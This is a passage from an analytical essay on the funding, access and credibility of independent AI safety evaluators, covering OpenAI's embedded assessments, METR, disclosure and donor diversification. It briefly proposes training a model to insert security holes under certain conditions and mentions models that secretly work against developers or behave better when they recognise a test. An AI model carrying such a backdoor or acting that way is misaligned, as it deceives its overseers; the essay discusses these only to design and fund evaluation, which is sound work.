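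The case that donors influence which subjects get studied is stronger. When Good Ventures stopped funding digital minds and invertebrate welfare, some groups lost money for those subjects, although nobody asked them to change a result. The wording of a grant programme can have a similar effect. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts, argues that calls for technical proposals discourage research on human users before anyone has written an application. Its examples are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British government's Alignment Project.

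Governments have their own interests too. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* introduces a review prompted by the concern that government involvement can endanger the integrity of research. In AI, CAISI's choice to evaluate DeepSeek is an example of a government steering what gets studied, but we can't infer from that choice whether CAISI treated DeepSeek more harshly than it would have treated an American company. Joint funding by a regulator and an industry, as at the Health Effects Institute, is a partial remedy.

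### An experiment for AI evaluation

AI researchers could run a better experiment than most other fields can, because they can create a model with a known flaw. For example, they could train a model to insert security holes into code under certain conditions and then see which evaluators found the problem and reported it. Such an experiment could measure selection, steering and alteration separately:

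1. Every evaluator tests the same practice model and writes a report. AI companies, donors and government bodies then read the reports and say whom they would hire. If companies prefer the evaluators who gave milder warnings, that is selection.
2. The organisers ignore those preferences and randomly assign each evaluator to a company, a donor or a government body, which pays the fee. The fee, the deadline, access to the models and the right to publish are the same for everyone.
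3. Each evaluator chooses three tests from a list of ten. If those working for companies avoid the tests most likely to embarrass a company, that is steering.
4. Each evaluator tests one model with a hidden flaw and one without, and writes a report on both. Reviewers who don't know who paid then grade the reports. Any difference in how evaluators describe the same evidence is alteration.

The model without a flaw tests for exaggerated warnings, which matter most for evaluators working for worried donors. The organisers should also tell a random half of the evaluators that their funder will choose whom to hire again, and the other half that a lottery will decide. This would separate the effect of who pays from the effect of wanting another contract, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't do. The promise of further work would have to be real, or evaluators might not take it seriously.

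Suppose 70% of evaluators would report the flaw under one funder and 50% under another. The experiment would need about 93 evaluators for each of the three types of funder, or 279 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each worked for a month, at GovAI's cost of roughly $300,000 per post a year, the evaluators would cost about $7 million, which is less than 5% of Resolution's grant.

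Recruiting participants would be harder than raising the money, since METR has only about 35 staff. The organisers would probably have to include security testers and doctoral students, who may respond to funders differently from established evaluators. A month is also too short to reproduce the friendships and habits that develop over years of working with one client. To study those, researchers could follow the bond study's approach and wait until an evaluator changes how it is paid, then compare its reports before and after the change with those of another evaluator that tested the same models but whose funding did not change.

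## Does control of access matter more than money?

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still needs their cooperation. To test a model before its release, it needs access to the model. To judge a company's safeguards, it needs internal records and staff who can explain them, and it usually needs the company's permission to publish what it learns. Some people therefore think control of access matters more than money. A company can influence an evaluator it has never paid by deciding what the evaluator sees and whether it gets access again.

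Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. A funding rule can't stop this either. METR refuses company money, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### What a donor can replace

In-kind support falls between money and access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some assessors decline it. Credits for a released model are almost as good as cash, because a donor could replace $1 million of lost credits by giving the evaluator $1 million to buy the same tokens. But an unreleased model isn't for sale, so no donor can replace access to it.

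The same document includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. Under these terms, anything a tester learns by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester needs written approval to publish it. Even an evaluator that designs and pays for its own test has no right to release the results without that approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research have both published reports after such reviews.

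### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit some, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published principles for assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

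OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The table is based on OpenAI's text, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and on the assessors' announcements.

| Assessor | What it will study | Some of the terms |
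|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within the run and the agreed access |
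| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |

OpenAI is providing Transluce with computing, devices and a workspace, but isn't paying the organisation or its staff. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's work may be useful to OpenAI, but an assessor that writes mainly for the company's researchers gives the public less of a check on the company.

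OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it has assessed. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check people who will see its secrets, but the approval requirement also gives OpenAI a say in who judges it. OpenAI would have less influence if it had to give written reasons for rejecting someone.

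Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is not an outside arbitrator, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

### What OpenAI can keep from the public

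Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger restriction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. If Transluce found such a problem in an internal-only model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. Apollo's terms are better here, since one of its two reports will cover internal use.

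Apollo faces a different limit on publishing what it learns from conversations. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company delay or block the most useful kind of evidence. The right to report a refusal is therefore valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

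### The critics and the open letter

Several researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

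OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot, but the critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published two months before the pilot, gives a more detailed standard for comparison. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, whose organisations would benefit from better access.

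| What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for | What OpenAI's pilot offers |
|---|---|
| The same access as senior staff who assess similar risks | Selected models, records and employees |
| Redactions only for specific reasons, such as privacy or security, and within a time limit | Transluce may have to cut any non-public information; Apollo may have to cut confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
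| Openness about the evaluator's access and terms | Apollo and Transluce can describe both |
| Direct contact with the company's board | Transluce can approach the Safety and Security Committee |
| Protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after a harsh report | Transluce has no fee to lose, but it needs OpenAI's agreement for a fuller assessment in 2027 |

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. If Transluce's first report embarrasses OpenAI, the company could offer less access next time without breaking any promise about money.

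### The terms of METR's risk report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each of four companies. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control, and METR wrote the public version. A company could also withdraw without public notice, so readers couldn't tell whether any had done so.

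METR takes no money from the companies, but it admits that its working relationships with them shaped its judgements. This supports the view that access can influence findings, though it is unclear how much or in which direction. METR also designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so it needs companies to agree again, just as a paid evaluator needs clients to renew their contracts.

Letting companies withdraw silently probably helped persuade them to join, since they risked less bad publicity by trying. But it also removed much of the pressure to stay. METR could keep most of the benefit by letting companies withdraw silently until a fixed date and naming any that left later.

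### The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissals

OpenAI gave METR and researchers from Redwood a different kind of access when it asked them to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as the work went on. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

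OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. One allegation was that staff had improperly shared information with METR. SecurityWeek (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, apparently about these dismissals, that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The three believe their dealings with outsiders stayed within what their jobs allowed. They say that Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood at the time, and that the investigation needed close communication to build trust. By their account, Wang's case involved accidental access to an executive's email.

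Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the public record doesn't show what Korbak shared or what the rules said at the time. OpenAI is entitled to dismiss people who leak secrets, but even if this dismissal was justified, other employees may now tell evaluators less, as the three say they fear. Even with a perfect contract, an evaluator would learn less if the engineers it interviewed were afraid to volunteer information.

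Korbak and colleagues also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting outside evaluators' access. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of the four embedded assessors, but Korbak thinks the fear about access has come true. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

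### Meta's 2020 election research

Meta's research on the 2020 American election shows how much a company can control even when outside researchers have strong rights over publication. Meta worked with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected users' political attitudes. It didn't pay the academics, who had the final say over the content of their papers. In some experiments, the team changed what consenting users saw in their feeds, which required Meta's cooperation.

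But Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them to explain what it contained. Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project from outside, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. He still argued that the project wasn't a model for future work, because its independence was "independence by permission".

In 2024, other researchers pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking of posts around the election, while one of the experiments was running. The experiment compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first, so the "usual" feed may not have been typical. This shows that a company can control what researchers are studying even when they control every word of the paper, though it doesn't show that Meta meant to affect the result.

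### The case for voluntary access

Evaluators can still make important findings when companies admit them voluntarily. Apollo argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show how a company monitors its models, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

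METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is probably the best example. Outsiders could not have made it from public information, and NPR reports that it raised concern about how soon AI might build more powerful AI by itself. People in the field responded by calling for new regulation. Anthropic had let an outside evaluator gather evidence that could lead to tighter rules for the company. Three weeks before METR published the assessment, Anthropic announced that it was starting to give a METR team employee-like access.

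Giving outsiders access can also improve a company's own methods. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible so that it could estimate the worst case. It asked outside assessors to review this work because few of them had the infrastructure to repeat it. OpenAI changed the training after their comments and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

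These examples are good evidence that evaluators should often accept imperfect access. They are weaker evidence that voluntary access is enough, because there are no evaluators' reports from companies that refuse to let them in. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even when evaluators are let in, their work "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

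Access probably matters more than money for evaluators of unreleased models, because they can look for other donors but only the developer can grant access to the model. Money matters more for much of the field. Losing a main funder would be worse for GovAI or Resolution than losing contact with OpenAI, because GovAI can study regulation using public documents and Resolution can do much of its theoretical work without any company's confidential information.

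### What a legal right of access would change

The idea of embedded evaluators draws on nuclear safety, as Bak-Coleman points out. In the United States, government inspectors work full-time at nuclear power plants. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them an office and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. The government recovers most of the regulator's costs through fees on the industry. An owner therefore can't exclude an inspector over a harsh report or stop paying for inspections.

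No AI evaluator has a comparable position. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's power under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to a model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the right belongs to the Commission, so METR can't use it to get access to OpenAI's models unless the Commission appoints METR.

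The EU's voluntary code of practice goes a little further by calling for signatories to use qualified outside evaluators in many cases. This leaves open who qualifies. The AI Office has discussed that question with experts at a workshop, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to give any evaluator access. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent evaluators, but an evaluator can't use that pledge to demand access to a particular model. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right of access either. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*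 that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

A legal right of access would stop a company from punishing a bad report by withholding its next model. It would do less to make staff speak openly, because an employee can answer every question accurately without mentioning a problem the evaluator didn't know to ask about. The law would also need to protect employees who volunteer information, or companies could meet its formal requirements and still keep evaluators from learning about problems.

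Someone would also have to decide which evaluators get the right of access. If governments decide, they take over some of the power companies have now, and they have their own interests. For example, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute. An independent licensing body with published criteria and a right of appeal would be safer than leaving each decision to a minister.

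Companies may resist giving access even when the law clearly requires it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to give researchers access to certain data. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the European Commission fined the social media company X €120 million, partly for failing to provide this access. An AI evaluator that waited two years for access would be testing a model the company had long since replaced, so a right of access would need a deadline of days or weeks.

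## Do people believe findings more when the funding looks independent?

An evaluator with secure funding and good access still achieves little if nobody believes its reports. Most experiments on whether readers care who funded a study come from medicine, where doctors have to decide how far to trust a drug company's trial of its own product.

### Doctors reading drug trials

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 responded. Each doctor read summaries of three trials that differed in quality. One summary named a large drug company as the funder, one named the NIH and one named no funder.

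The odds that the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a high-quality trial as after a medium-quality one. But at the same level of quality, the odds were 48% lower when a company had paid for the trial than when the NIH had (95% confidence interval 29% to 63%). If half the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, only about a third would be after an otherwise identical company-funded trial.

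Two other experiments found no clear effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French family doctors one summary each of a real company-funded trial. Naming the company raised the doctors' average confidence by only 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Also disclosing the researchers' ties to the company lowered confidence by 0.4 points compared with no disclosure. That difference could easily be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a drop of about a point.

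*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) tested how credible 395 psychiatrists in the Netherlands found results about an invented drug. The average credibility score was 4.64 out of 10 with company funding and 4.76 without. Yet they agreed strongly (8.0 out of 10) that a drug company can influence a study's results.

The most likely explanation for the difference is how much attention the doctors paid to funding. Kesselheim's doctors knew that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), and they saw different funders one after another. The French and Dutch doctors didn't know the purpose and read only one summary each. Readers may therefore discount company-funded findings mostly when something makes them think about the funding. In AI, people who dislike a report's findings can easily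 remind readers who funded it.

### How large the discount should be

Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors were discounting even large, well-designed trials. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) reports their argument that a trial's methods should matter more than its funder. The NEJM blog post gives the opposing view that a trial can look rigorous in a summary even if the company chose a weak comparison drug or left an earlier failure unpublished.

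The second view is stronger, given the evidence that drug companies' trials favour their products. But The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that this evidence doesn't settle how large the discount should be, and warns against assuming that other funders have no conflicts.

The right discount also depends on what the report concludes. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous ability. An evaluator with no conflict of interest warns about 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, while a paid evaluator warns about 60% of the dangerous models and 3% of the safe ones. The table shows how likely a model is to be dangerous given each possible report.

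| Report | Unconflicted evaluator | Paid evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 17% | 29% |
| Warning | 94% | 95% |

A reader should trust the paid evaluator's reassurance less, but its warning just as much. A reader who dismisses everything it publishes will miss its warnings, which are its most believable findings. The reverse applies to an evaluator whose donors fear AI, so its reassuring reports deserve the most trust.

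The Dutch psychiatrists didn't reason like this. They rated favourable results 0.8 points less credible than unfavourable ones, but the gap was about the same whoever had funded the study.

### What the public thinks

The public seems warier of companies than those doctors were. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested how people reacted to research teams with different partners. Michigan State University's *Public skeptical of research if tied to a company* (2017) reports that many people distrusted research on health risks if a company took part, even one with a good reputation.

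In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 52.1% of Americans supported industry funding for AI research. Someone could consistently want AI companies to pay for research and still doubt the findings if the companies chose the researchers. This is roughly the argument for a pooled fund or a levy.

People surveyed about who should oversee AI favour outsiders, but which outsiders they favour varies between surveys. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate auditing, cite polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to both company self-assessment and government testing. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults to choose among six arrangements, including the US government, a private company and no oversight. Partnerships between countries and partnerships between governments and companies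 were the most popular. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for regulation, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked above AI companies.

These answers measure reactions to labels such as "independent experts". Respondents who like that label haven't seen the experts' list of donors, and might change their minds after a critic described it.

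Funding that looks independent may not remove the public's main doubt about AI scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence rather than because they thought them biased.

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, ran an experiment that varied five features of the AI companies they described to participants. Transparency and concern for the public raised trust most. Following outside standards also raised it, while technical performance mattered less.

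None of these researchers varied who had paid for an AI safety finding. They could do so cheaply by showing people the same evaluation and naming the funder as an AI company, a donor with AI shares, a government or a pooled fund. About 250 readers for each version, or 1,000 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between any two versions.

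### Attacks on the donors

Many of the largest donors to AI safety have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Critics draw opposite conclusions from these links. Some think the donors pay researchers to exaggerate the dangers of AI, while others think the donors are too close to AI companies to oppose them. A tie to a donor therefore isn't enough to show that a finding is biased, or in which direction. The critic also has to explain what the donor can do and how that would change the work.

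David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's AI adviser, argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her count, these donors had given more than $1 billion in total. Open Philanthropy, which she named as by far the largest donor, objected.

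Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, and Sacks suggests how donors could make people distrust AI, by paying for campaigns that frighten them. But he would need evidence that the campaigns changed people's minds, since people could also distrust AI because of its effect on their jobs or their children's schoolwork, or because of the companies' own warnings. His argument is also about public opinion, and an evaluator's test results could be correct even if every campaign that quoted them was misleading. If financial ties were enough to discredit a view, they would also discredit the views of a technology investor who opposes regulation.

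Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 put the total at nearly $3 billion. Much of the increase could be new giving, since Manifund expects $1.85 billion in 2026 alone. The larger problem is that her count combines money to study the risks with money to reduce them, so it can include both a laboratory's computing bill and a campaign for a moratorium. The total shows how large the field has become, but not how much any donor spends on persuading the public or whether the donor has any say over a particular report.

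Another map, *The $43 Billion Machine* by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, is harder to interpret. Its headline figure combines $5.9 billion that donors have spent with $37.8 billion they have promised, so about 86% of it is still unspent. The network the report describes includes Anthropic's founders, investors and employees, and the money goes to left-of-centre causes as well as AI policy. The New York Post used it in an article about "AI doomerism", which Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called deceptive.

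By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics of the administration called this a distraction from growing public concern. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators were also criticised for their ties to the movement as the White House and the industry discussed how to regulate AI in a way people would trust. An evaluator may therefore lose influence because of its donors' reputation, even if nobody finds an error in its work.

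### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics to ask who was funding them. They included Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating several groups that had started to oppose its restructuring after he sued. Kwon noted that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and he described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them.

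OpenAI's question about Musk was legitimate, because people reading a campaign against the company would want to know if a rival had secretly paid for it. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that OpenAI had also asked for his private communications with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. A list of donors and amounts would have answered the funding question without exposing any of those people. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

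### Ties to the AI industry

Connor Williams (2026) makes the opposite complaint to Sacks's. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead.

Marriages, jobs and investments link Coefficient Giving's circle to Anthropic, though some people dispute how much these ties mean. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as a key figure in the early days of effective altruism, but he now denies any link to it. The ties could plausibly affect funding decisions, since donors with Anthropic shares would lose money if a campaign to stop the company succeeded.

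However, Weiss-Blatt counts Buterin among the movement's donors, and Buterin's gift left the Future of Life Institute free to call for a pause. Donors from the same circle evidently support groups with very different attitudes to the companies. No funding rule could answer Williams's second charge, which is about beliefs, because a donor with no shares might still welcome a future run by AI.

Bak-Coleman's argument also relies on both ties and mechanisms, and the mechanisms are the stronger part. He maps links among billionaires, AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked at a research centre and a grantmaker that Bak-Coleman connects with effective altruism.

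A career like that doesn't show where someone's sympathies lie. In 2025 Hedley helped organise an open letter asking state attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Former employees can be a company's best-informed critics, and a field this small will recruit many of them. But Bak-Coleman is more concerned with how the whole structure looks to the public than with anyone's intentions.

Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1, the Forum's standard, are easier to act on. After evaluators cited the standard in their defence, he argued that it lets their donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a rich father invests in his children's AI company. The son gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and founds an evaluator funded by the father's charity. The evaluator takes no money from the company, but its donor gains if the company does well. The Forum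 could fix this by requiring evaluators to ask their main donors about such stakes and publish the answers.

SE Gyges also argues that, under the plan to place METR inside Anthropic, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Readers can check that claim against the agreement, and a better agreement could fix the problem.

### What disclosure can and can't do

A good disclosure lets readers check for themselves how funding could have influenced the findings. They need donors' names to find out who has a stake in the result, and the amounts to see whether the organisation could afford to lose a donor. The purpose of each grant shows whether the donor chose the research question. Transparify, a group that rated think tanks, reserved its top mark for those that listed every donor, the amounts and the projects they paid for.

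In medicine, disclosure also covers researchers' own financial ties. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, includes grants, shares, speaking fees, consultancy and patents. It also asks researchers to report what they did to limit the influence of those ties, and stresses that a conflict of interest is a risk, not evidence of wrongdoing.

Here is an inadequate statement from an invented evaluator:

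> Philanthropic grants support our work. We are fully independent of AI companies.

An adequate one might read:

> We spent $10 million in 2026. The Hill Foundation gave $6 million of this as core funding, which ends in December 2027. Its main donor owns shares in Company A, whose model we assess here. Company A gave us tokens worth $400,000 and removed two passages from this report as confidential. Neither removal changed our conclusions. One of our five authors worked at Company A until March 2025 and did not grade the results. No funder saw a draft.

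Both statements could be true of the same organisation, but only the second lets a reader see that the evaluator depends heavily on one donor that would gain from a mild report.

Even a full disclosure leaves readers to judge what the ties mean. The Incidental Economist noted that three of the Kesselheim study's nine authors had received money from drug companies or their trade association, but decided that this didn't make the study less credible. Another reader could reasonably disagree. Insiders may also be too forgiving. *The influence of stakeholder interests on safety outcome reporting in psychedelic research* cites a 2018 analysis in which people with a personal interest in a field judged its researchers' conflicts more leniently. That is a reason for METR to let outsiders apply its "reasonable person" test.

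Disclosure also depends on honesty and memory. In the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, most articles whose authors had recent company ties didn't mention them. An outside auditor could use an evaluator's accounts to check the financial ties it discloses, but not its staff's friendships.

Disclosure also doesn't change anyone's incentives, and the psychedelics paper warns that it can deepen distrust. Some researchers the paper cites would rather end financial relationships between scientists and industry. Critics may also use a published list of donors to attack the people on it. An evaluator could reasonably leave out people who give $500, but not a donor who provides a tenth of its budget.

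Openness about methods may increase trust more than a longer list of donors. Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues found in *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions* that people trusted both universities and companies working on genetically modified crops more after reading that the industry used open research practices. Evaluators can't publish everything, because a detailed test for biological weapons could help someone build a weapon. But they can let a second evaluator with different funders repeat the test and publish whether it got the same result.

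## Does having several funders make an organisation more stable?

An organisation with several funders still has income if one of them leaves, perhaps over a report that funder disliked. Charities therefore often hear that they should spread their income over as many sources as possible. Research supports this advice only modestly.

### Studies of nonprofits

In 2019 ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager published a meta-analysis on whether nonprofits with more varied income are in better financial health. They pooled 296 estimates from 40 studies and found a small average benefit. They explain in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* that varied income helped in some studies but made no difference or did harm in others.

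"Financial health" can mean growth, steady income, large reserves or survival, and a change that improves one can worsen another. Mayer and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue*, found that nonprofits that replaced some earned income with donations had steadier but lower revenue. When donations replaced investment income, revenue became steadier and higher. The effect depended on which source replaced which, so an average across all nonprofits was bound to be small.

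New sources of income also cost money to find and manage. That may help explain why *Revenue composition and financial health*, which covered 11,335 emergency health and humanitarian nonprofits from 2003 to 2020, found that having varied sources of income harmed their finances.

AI safety organisations may gain more than most nonprofits from diversifying their income. Research by Qu, reviewed in Choi's *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* (2025), suggests that diversification helps nonprofits that rely on donations or government money more than those that rely on sales. But most of this research measures diversification by types of income, such as donations, government grants, fees and investments. By that measure, an institute funded by five foundations is no more diversified than an institute funded by one. The studies therefore offer little evidence on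 whether GovAI or METR should look for another foundation.

### Funders who lose money together

Choi's own study followed American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. Before the 2008 recession, those with more varied income had steadier revenue. This advantage faded during the recession, and when Choi counted only 2008 and 2009 as the recession, nonprofits with more varied income had slightly less steady revenue. The finding is tentative, because the effect wasn't significant in any period once Choi left out universities and hospitals, but it fits what we would expect, since a recession hurts donors, customers and investments at once.

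A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose an organisation has n funders who give equal amounts on average. Each one's yearly giving has a standard deviation of s, as a percentage of its average gift, and the correlation between any two funders is c. A correlation of 0 means that their giving is unrelated, and 1 means that it rises and falls in step. The standard deviation of the organisation's total income is then:

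s × √[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

This comes from adding n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of cs², then dividing by n² because each funder supplies one nth of the total. Taking the square root of the result gives the standard deviation.

If s is 40% and five funders have a correlation of 0.8, the part under the square root is (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5, or 0.84. Its square root is about 0.92, so total income has a standard deviation of 37%. The table gives results for other cases.

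| Equal funders | c = 0 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 28% | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| 10 | 13% | 27% | 36% |

For an organisation with a $10 million budget and five independent funders, a year one standard deviation below average would reduce income by $1.8 million. If the funders' grants had a correlation of 0.8, the loss would be $3.7 million. At GovAI's cost per post, the organisation would lose six posts in the first case and twelve in the second.

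Adding funders of the same kind adds little stability. With a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand funders would leave the standard deviation at about 36%, while two uncorrelated funders would reduce it to 28%. An organisation with four donors from the technology industry would benefit more from a donor whose money comes from elsewhere than from a fifth technology donor.

### How much of the money depends on AI shares

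Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a promise worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund. The company matches employees' share donations with more shares, but many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring.

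Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. An evaluator funded by the Foundation, an Anthropic founder and Jaan Tallinn would have three funders, but the wealth of all three rises and falls with the price of AI shares.

The technology news site TNW argues in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger. It notes that Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year in new giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. The estimate could also fall a long way if valuations dropped.

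A donor could reply that if AI shares fell because models had stopped improving, the field could manage with less money, since there would be fewer new dangers to study. On this view, it's useful for donors to hold AI shares, because they will have the most to give when progress is fastest and the work is most urgent.

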